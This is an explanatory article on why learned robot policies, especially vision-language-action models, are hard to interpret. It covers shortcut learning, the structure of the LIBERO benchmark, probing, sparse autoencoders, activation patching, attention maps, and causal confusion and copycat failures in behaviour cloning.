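# Why robot policies are hard to inspect, and how to tell learned skill from shortcuts

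## What is a learned robot policy, and when has it learned a task?

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. It takes in an observation from cameras and joint sensors, sometimes along with a person's instruction like "put the bowl on the plate", and returns an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. In a learned policy, the rule is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them from examples or trial and error.

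Researchers usually judge such a policy by its success rate, which is the share of many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, in which it finishes the job on a real robot or in a simulator. A policy that succeeds often may be responding to the things the task depends on, or to something that merely went along with them in training, such as the camera angle or an object's usual place. The success rate is the same in either case as long as the two still occur together.

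Older methods of robot control leave less room for this doubt. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of asking a robot to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. A symbolic planner stores explicit statements about the scene (the book is on the table, the gripper is empty), along with the conditions under which each skill applies and the effects it should have. It searches for a sequence in which each step makes the next one possible: approach the table, pick up the book, approach the sofa, put the book down. Anyone who reads the plan can see that the robot went to the table because the book was there. But engineers have to supply the skills and the descriptions of the world, which is hard to do for every kitchen and every object. A learned policy spares them much of that work but doesn't provide a readable plan.

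### Training by imitation and by reward

Most of the policies relevant here come from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict a demonstrator's actions. A person steers the robot through the task, often by remote control, while the robot records pairs of an observation $o$ and the person's action $a$. Training adjusts the network's parameters to give the recorded actions high probability by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid o)$, where $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ after observation $o$.

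Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. For a task with a clear finish, the reward can be as simple as 1 when the goal condition holds and 0 otherwise. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines this objective for its simulated tasks but uses behaviour cloning instead, because such a sparse reward is hard to learn from. An untrained arm that moves at random almost never finishes a task, so it almost never earns a reward.

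A demonstration records a person's movement but not which features of the scene led the person to make it. A reward likewise records that the robot reached the goal but not which cue guided it there.

Once trained, a policy normally runs in a closed loop. The robot acts, observes the result, and feeds the new observation back into the network, so it can respond when a cup slides or a grasp slips. Quartey points out that, unlike in ordinary prediction problems, the policy's own actions affect what it sees next. An early error can bring the arm to a position that the demonstrator rarely visited, where the training data offer little guidance and a second error is more likely. Feedback helps with small deviations, but it does not guarantee that the demonstrations covered the robot's current situation.

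### Inside a vision-language-action model

Many recent general-purpose policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). They are built around a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text to relate pictures to words. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential example from the company Physical Intelligence.

At each decision, π0 takes in two or three camera images, the written instruction and the robot's current joint angles. Encoders convert these into lists of numbers in a common format. The vision-language model, with about 3 billion parameters, processes the images and the instruction together. A second network, the action expert, has 300 million parameters. It combines the resulting internal activations with the joint angles to generate an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted in one step. Each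 chunk holds 50 actions, or one second of motion at the model's top rate of 50 actions per second. A robot can carry out the first part of a chunk before taking new pictures and generating another, but until then it moves based on the old pictures.

Designs differ in how the two networks connect. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0's successor, π0.5, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, the action expert and the vision-language model share their attention layers, which determine what information a network combines. GR00T N1.7 passes the vision-language model's output to the action expert through dedicated layers, only some of which have access to the words of the instruction. In both models, the action expert receives information about the camera images and the instruction only through the vision-language model. If the vision-language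 model fails to work out which plate "the left plate" is, no later part of the model can correct the mistake. Other VLAs have no action expert and represent movements as entries in the language model's vocabulary.

The action expert has to cope with the fact that a situation often permits several good movements. A gripper can go round an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a network that simply averaged the demonstrations might steer straight into it. π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 avoid the averaging with flow matching, a method that starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible action chunk. In the version that Wulff and Cangelosi give (with the symbols slightly changed), training minimises

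$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,o)-(x_1-x_0)\big\rVert^2,\qquad x_\tau=(1-\tau)\,x_0+\tau\,x_1 .$$

Here $x_1$ is an action chunk from a demonstration, and $x_0$ is a same-sized list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The value of $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture $x_\tau$, which is pure noise at $\tau=0$ and the demonstrated chunk at $\tau=1$. Now $o$ stands for the observation and instruction as the vision-language model encodes them, and $\theta$ for the network's parameters. The network's output $f_\theta$ should match $x_1-x_0$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The double bars and square give the squared size of the mismatch, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over demonstrations, noise draws and values of $\tau$.

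Suppose an action is a single number, the demonstrator's action was 4, and the random draw was −2. Halfway between them, at $\tau=0.5$, the mixture is 1, and the correct direction is 6. Half a step in that direction leads from 1 to 4, the demonstrated action. At run time there is no demonstration, so π0 draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps, each covering a tenth of the way. If some demonstrations went left and others went right, different noise draws can lead to different routes. The ten steps refine the whole chunk before the arm begins to carry it out, so $\tau$ does not represent physical time.

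### Relevant and irrelevant factors

None of this machinery specifies which parts of the observation the movement should depend on. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) treats an observation as the product of many underlying factors, including the objects present, their positions, the instruction, the background and the camera's viewpoint. It divides these into task-relevant factors, $u$, which causally determine the right action, and task-irrelevant factors, $v$, which are all the others. When the task is to pick up a cup, the cup's position and the instruction belong to $u$, while the wallpaper and the lighting belong to $v$.

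Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, express the ideal in one line:

$$P(a \mid u,v)=P(a \mid u).$$

Changing the irrelevant factors while the relevant ones stay fixed should not change the probabilities of the policy's actions. A policy takes a shortcut when it relies on an irrelevant factor that predicted the right action in training.

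The equality concerns the factors behind the image, not its pixels. If someone moves the camera, the pixels change, and a competent policy has to process the new image differently to produce the same arm movement. Satisfying the equality is not enough to show skill, because a policy that never moves also satisfies it. To have learned a task, a policy must also respond correctly to $u$. For example, when the cup moves, the arm must reach for its new position.

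Shortcuts become possible when $u$ and $v$ vary together in the training data. (Xing and colleagues measure how strongly they vary together using mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other.) In one test, they trained π0 further on real-robot data in which one instruction always came with one camera viewpoint and a second instruction with another. When they then gave the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. The new combination of a familiar viewpoint and familiar wording was enough to make the situation out of distribution, that is, unlike those in the training data.

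### The cup and the bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example in its work on robots that learn to make coffee. A person teaches a robot to pick up a cup, and in every demonstration the cup happens to stand next to a bowl. The person cares only about the cup, but the recordings alone don't show whether the robot should go to the cup or to a spot beside the bowl.

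Suppose that the bowl always stands 10 cm to the right of the cup. Measure positions along the counter in centimetres, with $c$ for the cup and $b$ for the bowl, so that $b=c+10$ throughout training. Let the policy choose the place to reach for by the formula

$$\text{reach}=w_1\,c+w_2\,(b-10),\qquad w_1+w_2=1 .$$

The weight $w_1$ measures how much the policy relies on the cup, and $w_2$ how much it relies on the bowl. In training $b-10$ equals $c$, so any two weights that sum to 1 give the right answer, $(w_1+w_2)\,c=c$. A thousand more demonstrations with the same spacing would not narrow the choice of weights. Dai and colleagues prove the general version for linear policies. When some inputs duplicate others in this way, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the demonstrations exactly, and all of them give the same output in any new scene that preserves the pattern.

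If someone slides the bowl another 20 cm to the right without moving the cup, the term $b-10$ becomes $c+20$, and the reach misses the cup by $20\,w_2$ cm.

| Weights ($w_1$, $w_2$) | What the policy relies on | Error in training | Error after the bowl moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | the cup | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| (0.5, 0.5) | both equally | 0 cm | 10 cm |
| (0, 1) | the bowl | 0 cm | 20 cm |

The middle row shows why reliance on a shortcut should be treated as a matter of degree. That policy relies on both the cup and the bowl, so "has it learned the task?" has no clear yes-or-no answer. A success rate can also hide how much a policy relies on the shortcut. Suppose a gripper can still close on the cup when it is up to 2 cm off. A policy with $w_2=0.1$ then passes the test with the moved bowl because it misses by exactly 2 cm, but it would fail if the bowl moved 30 cm. A policy that relies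 on the bowl alone also passes if the tester moves the bowl by no more than 2 cm.

The verdict also depends on the range of situations considered. If the bowl is always in the same position relative to the cup, all the policies in the table move identically, and $P(a \mid u,v)=P(a \mid u)$ holds for each of them because the cup's position determines the bowl's. A range that is too wide causes the opposite problem. Every policy that depends on cameras fails in a dark room, and a bowl between the gripper and the cup is an obstacle, so its position becomes relevant. A useful claim therefore includes its range, for example that this policy reaches for the cup correctly wherever the bowl stands on this counter, as long as the cup stays visible and the path to it stays clear.

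In the idealised example, a single demonstration with the bowl somewhere else rules out every setting except (1, 0), because only that setting still predicts the person's movement exactly. One such demonstration may not correct a large network that learns from thousands of imperfect demonstrations, because getting one exception wrong adds very little to the average error that training reduces.

### LIBERO, the common test bed

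Much of the evidence about VLAs comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. They built it to study how a robot can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones, but VLA researchers now use it as a general measure of ability. It has 130 tasks for a robot arm in virtual kitchens, living rooms and studies, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. A program decides whether a rollout succeeded by checking conditions such as whether the bowl is on the plate. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each: LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Long, whose tasks have more steps.

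The suites differ greatly in how much a policy needs the instruction to identify its task. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) established this from the task definition files. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so the policy has to get the goal from the instruction. The goals include turning on the stove, opening the middle drawer and putting the wine bottle on the rack. In LIBERO-Long, the ten tasks occupy nine scenes, and eight of those scenes have only one task each, so a policy can almost always identify the task by recognising the scene. The exception is a living room with two tasks, where the instruction specifies which pair of groceries goes into the basket.

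LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object are less straightforward. Every Spatial task asks the robot to put a black bowl on a plate, and each scene has two identical black bowls. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the instruction has to specify which bowl by describing where it is. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the same instruction redundant by construction, because the ten tasks have different starting layouts and the layout is enough to identify the task. Both descriptions are accurate. Someone seeing one of these scenes for the first time would need the instruction to choose a bowl, but a policy that has seen fifty demonstrations of each layout can learn which bowl to move in each one. LIBERO-Object has the same structure. The robot always puts one item into a basket and the instruction names the item, but each target comes with its own set of surrounding objects.

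In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scene alone reveals about the task. They trained a VLA on all four suites with the instruction hidden and compared it with a version that received the instruction as usual.

| Suite | Scenes for its ten tasks | What the instruction has to supply | Success without instruction | Success with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1, in ten layouts | which of two identical bowls, though the layout reveals it | 90.2% | 97.8% |
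| LIBERO-Object | 10 | which object, though its companions reveal it | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | almost nothing | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | the goal itself | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal is about what a policy would score by picking one of the ten goals at random and carrying it out well. On Spatial, Object and Long, a policy that has never received an instruction does nearly as well as one that has, or slightly better. A high score on those three suites is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows instructions, although these figures do not prove that a policy trained with instructions ignores them.

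Liu and colleagues kept the objects in LIBERO-Goal in fixed spatial relationships across all ten tasks so that only the goal would vary. A policy therefore needs the instruction to know that it should go to the stove, but it could still find the stove largely by remembering where it always is.

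## Why is it hard to see why a robot policy chose an action?

A success rate cannot show whether a policy recognises the stove or remembers where it stands, so the natural next step is to look inside the network. Looking inside works for a classical controller. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) note in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that such a controller's kinematics (the geometry relating joint angles to the hand's position) and control model are open to inspection by design. When an arm with this kind of controller misses a cup, an engineer can check where the vision software placed the cup, which joint angles the kinematics gave for that place, and whether the motors reached them.

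A policy trained end to end maps camera images straight to movements, with no labeled intermediate results. Researchers can record every activation (each number the network computes on the way to an action), but nobody assigned meanings to those numbers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. Someone watching cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or started closing too early. To find out from the activations, researchers must determine whether the network estimates the bowl's position at all, which numbers encode that estimate, and whether the movement depends on it.

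### Where the opacity comes from

Networks do not always store each concept in its own number. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. They call this superposition. The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. They trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

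Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with the value 1 also registers as $\cos 72^\circ\approx 0.31$ on each neighbour. A threshold can filter out an error of that size. But if two non-neighbouring features occur together, each registers only 0.19, while the absent feature between them registers 0.62. The arrangement works because such features rarely occur together.

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more almost perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. In superposition, a network uses these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their result on superposition applies to real networks. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless think superposition is why no single number in a policy's layer stands for something like "the gripper is grasping the black bowl".

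Because a language model outputs words, researchers can project its internal activations onto the vocabulary to see which words a layer favours. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, explain that this method does not carry over to VLAs, because a movement command has no place in the vocabulary. A meaningful outcome, such as a bowl on a plate, appears only after many correct steps. However, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that many vectors within π0 still favour recognisable groups of words, about as often as in the vision-language model that preceded its robot training.

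Feedback makes a policy's choices harder to explain, because a small internal change can grow from step to step, just as an early movement error does. Jin and colleagues saw this in OpenVLA, a VLA that writes each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. Slight disturbances in an early layer could change a token to the wrong value, and the errors compounded. In the failed rollouts, the policy typically ended up commanding almost no movement. Because the arm stayed still, the camera image didn't change, and the policy repeated the same command. Someone who saw only the failure might conclude that the disturbed layer held essential knowledge about the task.

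A claim about a policy's behaviour needs many complete rollouts to support it. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, 50 rollouts leave a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a real loss of 5 points. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all in simulation, to compare six models. On a physical arm, strong edits to the activations can cause large movements that endanger people nearby, so Jin and colleagues restricted their edits.

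Because networks are redundant, a deletion that changes nothing is weak evidence that the deleted part was unused. When Grant and colleagues removed one internal feature at a time, nothing changed in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, which is consistent with each concept being spread over several features. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup components in language models that take over when another component fails. In one case it cites, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

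### Information present and information used

Most confusion about what a policy "knows" comes from failing to distinguish the information present in a network from the information that drives its action. For example, the policy described earlier reaches for the cup by relying entirely on the bowl. Its cameras still capture the cup, so its activations may contain the cup's position even though the policy doesn't use it to reach.

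A probe tests for presence. It is a small model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the standard form,

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the probe gives accurate answers on new examples, a simple readout can recover the information from that layer.

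That does not mean the network learned it. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network with random parameters, and its layers still cut the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. The probe may also do the learning itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and checked how well probes could learn this meaningless task. They define a probe's selectivity as

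$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, although it was slightly more accurate on parts of speech.

Suppose a policy relies on the bowl to locate the cup, and one of its layers holds only the bowl's position $b$. If the spacing between them never changes, a probe on that layer can still report the cup's position perfectly by computing $b-10$, the same shortcut the policy uses. Only scenes with a different spacing would reveal this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the general problem that a probe can pick up a feature correlated with its label instead of the labelled property.

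To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on activations from the language model BERT, erased the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat a constant guess. They then ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations. Probes had identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Erasing coarse parts of speech reduced it from 94.12% to 61.92%, while erasing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.65%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not track how much word prediction depended on a property. The test covers only what happens after the altered layer, so BERT may have used phrase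 boundaries before that layer.

A failed probe can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines an image network that counts shapes. In the last layers, probes could read the total from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet the same swap changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1.

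VLAs show at least the first kind of mismatch. Grant and colleagues could identify the instruction type from late-layer activations with over 99% accuracy, even though the type had little effect on behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what a researcher thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without labels by rewriting each list of activations $h$ as a few active entries from a large learned set. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues use (with the notation simplified),

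$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the objective rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$, and the second penalises activity in $z$, so most of its entries end up at zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. If the method works, it undoes superposition by giving each quantity its own direction.

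Someone still has to name the features. Ahmed and colleagues accept a name only if the concept is present nearly every time the feature fires, and the feature fires on a large enough share of the concept's occurrences. Both conditions must also hold in episodes not used to choose the name. A name that passes describes when the feature fires. To test whether the policy uses the feature to choose actions, they hold the feature at a high value while the robot runs and check whether the arm moves as expected from the name.

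This is good evidence that the feature affects movement, but it may not show what the feature represents. A feature named "gripper near the bowl" could equally represent "gripper at this spot on the table" if the bowl never moved in the recordings. Grant and colleagues argue that steering one feature cannot distinguish these interpretations, because an object and its usual location vary together in every learned feature.

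An SAE can also have an excellent reconstruction score and still lose information the robot needs. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in one middle layer of OpenVLA with an SAE's reconstruction, which captured 99.9% of their variance, and the success rate fell from 68% to zero. Similar replacements in π0.5 left success at 95% or higher, so the damage depends on the policy and can't be predicted from the reconstruction score.

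### Activation patching and its approximation

Activation patching copies internal activations from one run of a network into another to see what they cause. Take one scene with two bowls and two instructions, "pick up the left bowl" (the clean run) and "pick up the right bowl" (the corrupted run). Researchers save the activations from the clean run, start the corrupted run, and overwrite one component with its saved value. Wulff and Cangelosi write the effect as

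$$\mathrm{AcP}=M(a\leftarrow a_{\text{clean}})-M(a_{\text{corrupt}}),$$

where $a$ is the component's activation and $M$ is a score for the output, such as how far the predicted movement is from a demonstrated one. Because nothing else was altered by hand, a change in $M$ shows that this component's activation influences the output.

Copying in the opposite direction can give a different result. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with an example in which two components, A and B, jointly determine a behaviour.

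| How A and B combine | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs both | No effect | The behaviour breaks |
| Either one is enough | The behaviour returns | No effect |

Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. A researcher who runs only one of these tests can miss part of the mechanism.

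Patching also traces only the effects of what differs between the two inputs. If the bowl stands beside the cup in both scenes, the experiment cannot show that the policy relies on the bowl, even if the measured effects are large. A positive result shows which activations influence the output, but not what information they carry. With robots, a change in one predicted movement may not change the outcome of the task, so Grant and colleagues carry the patch through a whole rollout, a method called activation injection.

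Each component needs its own patched run, which becomes expensive in a large network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients:

$$\mathrm{AP}=(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupt}})^{\top}\,\nabla_a M .$$

The formula uses the gradient $\nabla_a M$, the slope of the score in the corrupted run, and assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the clean run. Suppose $M=a^2$, with $a=0$ in the corrupted run and $a=3$ in the clean one. The slope at $a=0$ is 0, so the estimate is 0, but the true effect is 9.

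Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the leading error is $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. In the toy case, this term equals the missing 9. In the language models they tested, most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, and curvature at the patched component barely predicted that error. They recommend screening every component with little compute, then correcting only those whose error term is large relative to the estimate.

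How much this matters varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between estimated and actual effects ($R^2=0.27$). Among VLAs, Wulff and Cangelosi measured a correlation between the two of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, where the estimates were close to useless. Because the estimates can be this inaccurate, a high score is a reason to run the actual patch.

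### Heat maps

The most familiar way to visualize how a network works is to lay a heat map over the camera image. One kind, a saliency map, typically shades each pixel by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel, or by a related relevance score. These maps can find pixels that matter. Alain and Bengio describe a test by Binder and colleagues in which corrupting the pixels that such a method marked as most relevant hurt an image classifier more than corrupting random pixels. However, maps built on plain gradients share the weakness of attribution patching. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients give poor approximations when attention is saturated, and that real effects can disappear when positive and negative contributions cancel.

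An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_j$ that an attention layer uses to compute a weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ of vectors from different image patches and words. A large weight on a patch does not show what its vector contains or whether later layers use it. For example, by the last layers of Huang and Chang's counting network, even the vectors for empty background patches contained the total count for the whole image.

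*WorldGuide* (2026) presents maps showing little attention on wall tiles and countertops as proof of "strong immunity" to visual distractors. Establishing that would require changing the tiles and comparing the robot's movements. Attention can still offer useful clues. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that attention could stay on the original object after the instruction named a different one, which matched what the robots did.

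An attention map is harder to interpret when it looks right. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports that during the task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", attention moved from the stove to the pot as the work progressed. We would hope to see this from a policy that recognises stoves, but a policy that has only memorised the stove's location could produce the same pattern in a scene where the stove never moves.

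## How does copying demonstrations teach a policy false causes?

Besides the misleading cues that people build into a scene, such as a stove that never moves, demonstrations contain some that nobody put there. A demonstrator's action changes what the camera records a moment later, so the policy's input contains traces of past actions, which often predict the next action very well.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while the other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well. The network that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on. On the road, the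 light stays off until the car brakes, so this network doesn't start braking for a pedestrian.

This is causal confusion: an imitating policy mistakes something correlated with the demonstrator's action for its cause. The light and the driver's current action are correlated because both depend on the previous moment, when the driver was already braking. Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of all frames. If a passenger switched the light on by hand at random moments, the driver would still brake in about 10% of them. In the usual notation, where "do" marks a value that someone sets from outside,

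$$P(\text{brake}\mid \text{light on})\approx 1,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{light on}))=0.1 .$$

Behaviour cloning learns the first quantity, but safe driving depends on the second. The extra input makes the driver worse because it offers an easier way to predict the recordings. The light is one bright spot in a fixed place, whereas the real reasons to brake, including pedestrians, junctions and stopped cars, vary widely in appearance.

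### Why held-out demonstrations hide the fault

Engineers normally set some demonstrations aside and check the policy's predictions on them. This catches a policy that has memorised its training examples, but it misses causal confusion. The held-out recordings come from the same driver in the same car, so the light still comes on when the driver brakes.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered only 54% of the other policy's distance and had about twice as many collisions. This is consistent with causal confusion, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the history made the driving worse.

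To isolate the effect of a false cause, de Haan and colleagues added one, the demonstrator's previous action, to a policy's input. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without this addition, in three Atari games and two simulated control tasks, MountainCar (getting a car up a hill) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). In the games, the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out actions with almost no error, but those with the added input needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy with the number on screen had the lower prediction error but also the lower score.

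A more sophisticated analysis of the recordings would not necessarily separate true causes from false ones. In MountainCar, the two features that determined the action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it, and the planted feature shared 0.654. A standard test for causes measures how much information each feature adds once the previous moment is known. All three added less than 0.03 bits, so none would count as a cause under this test. The car's state follows almost entirely from its previous state and action, so even a true cause adds almost nothing new.

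### Selecting among candidate causes

The remedy from de Haan and colleagues therefore uses experiments. It starts by describing each observation $X$ as $n$ separate features. A candidate causal graph $G$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with a 1 for each feature that might cause the demonstrator's action. One network learns a policy for every candidate:

$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]).$$

The product $X\odot G$ sets the excluded features to zero. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can distinguish an excluded feature from one whose value happens to be zero. Each training step draws a new $G$ at random. After training, an engineer can remove the brake light from the input by changing one entry of $G$, without retraining the network.

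The next step is to find the right $G$ by intervention, in one of two ways. In the first, policy execution, the system picks a candidate $G$, runs its policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. A linear regression then weights each feature by whether including it went with higher or lower rewards, and the system tries promising combinations more often. For Pong, de Haan and colleagues compressed each image into 30 features, which allows more than a billion graphs. The regression has only 30 weights to estimate because it assumes that the features' contributions add up.

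With expert queries, the system instead collects situations where the candidate policies disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is ahead but the brake light is off. It asks the expert what to do in each one and keeps the policy that best matches the answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution found the true causes within tens of episodes. DAgger, an older method in which an expert labels situations the policy has reached, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to earn similar rewards. In two of the three games, including Pong, policy execution eliminated the entire loss caused by the planted number, but expert queries failed in all three.

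The method depends on separate features. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's features together, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Policy execution is also much easier to accept in a game than on a road, because it requires running bad candidate policies.

### The copycat problem

Many robots could benefit from a record of what they have just seen, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Two successive images do, but they also show what the demonstrator was just doing. A policy trained on them can learn to repeat the previous action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when successive actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the observation history.

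A driver at a traffic light might brake for the first 95 frames of a 100-frame recording and press the throttle for the last five. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts 98 of the 99 later actions correctly, missing only frame 96, when the driver sets off. A policy that uses the traffic light but misreads it in three of those frames gets only 96 right, so it scores lower than the policy that repeats actions. A higher frame rate makes the problem worse. With ten times as many frames, the same recording requires 999 predictions, and repetition gets 998 of them right.

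When the copycat drives a car that is stationary with the brake on, it keeps braking because each new pair of images shows a stationary car. The car therefore stays put even after the light turns green. If the policy draws its actions at random from the learned probabilities, the car eventually sets off, but the colour of the light doesn't affect when. Throttle followed braking once in 95 times in the recording, so the wait is 95 frames on average.

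The recorded test hides this because the mistake at frame 96 lasts only one frame. By frame 97 the driver's throttle is part of the history, and the copycat correctly repeats it. In closed-loop control, the policy's own actions create the history, so a missed start produces another image of a stationary car, which leads to another missed start.

Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern in six simulated robots whose policies received the joint positions from two successive moments. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's for all six robots, and for Hopper the prediction error was eight times lower. Some cloned policies for Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, never moved from rest. Removing the earlier observation lowered scores in five of the six tasks, because a robot needs to know its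 speed and can't work it out from one set of positions.

Their remedy aims to remove only the harmful part of the history. An encoder summarises the observations, and a second network learns to predict the previous action from the summary while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one, since the two are so similar. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so training pushes the encoder to discard only the information about the previous action that the next one doesn't already reveal. A further penalty limits how much information the summary can carry.

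The full method raised the reward from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper, where the expert scored 1,780. On Humanoid it raised the reward only from 565 to 671, against the expert's 4,963. Ranking policies by prediction error can be badly misleading, since on Hopper a version without the information penalty had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning on test data but more than twice its reward. Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement with camera images.

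### Does history still mislead robots?

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a real two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers without reopening them. Policies that received a history succeeded in 12.8% of attempts on average, slightly below the 14.4% for policies that saw only the present. In a task with marshmallows, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

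They attribute such failures to coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations include only a few. In a simulated task, the robot had to enter a seven-digit code. Extra training to report how many buttons it had pressed made those reports more accurate on unseen demonstrations, but on the policy's own rollouts, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. They replace the full history with a few key images, such as the moment a button goes down. A vision-language model selects these images using criteria that people write for each task. This method raised average success on the real robot to 53.6%.

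Longer action chunks also help. In the traffic example, a policy that relies on repetition and predicts ten actions at once makes a mistake in every chunk that includes the start, so it makes ten errors instead of one. Sobol Mark and colleagues predicted the task's progress from a policy's internal features. With chunks of 10 actions, the prediction error was 7.2 times as large on the policy's own rollouts as on demonstrations; with chunks of 50, it was 2.9 times as large.

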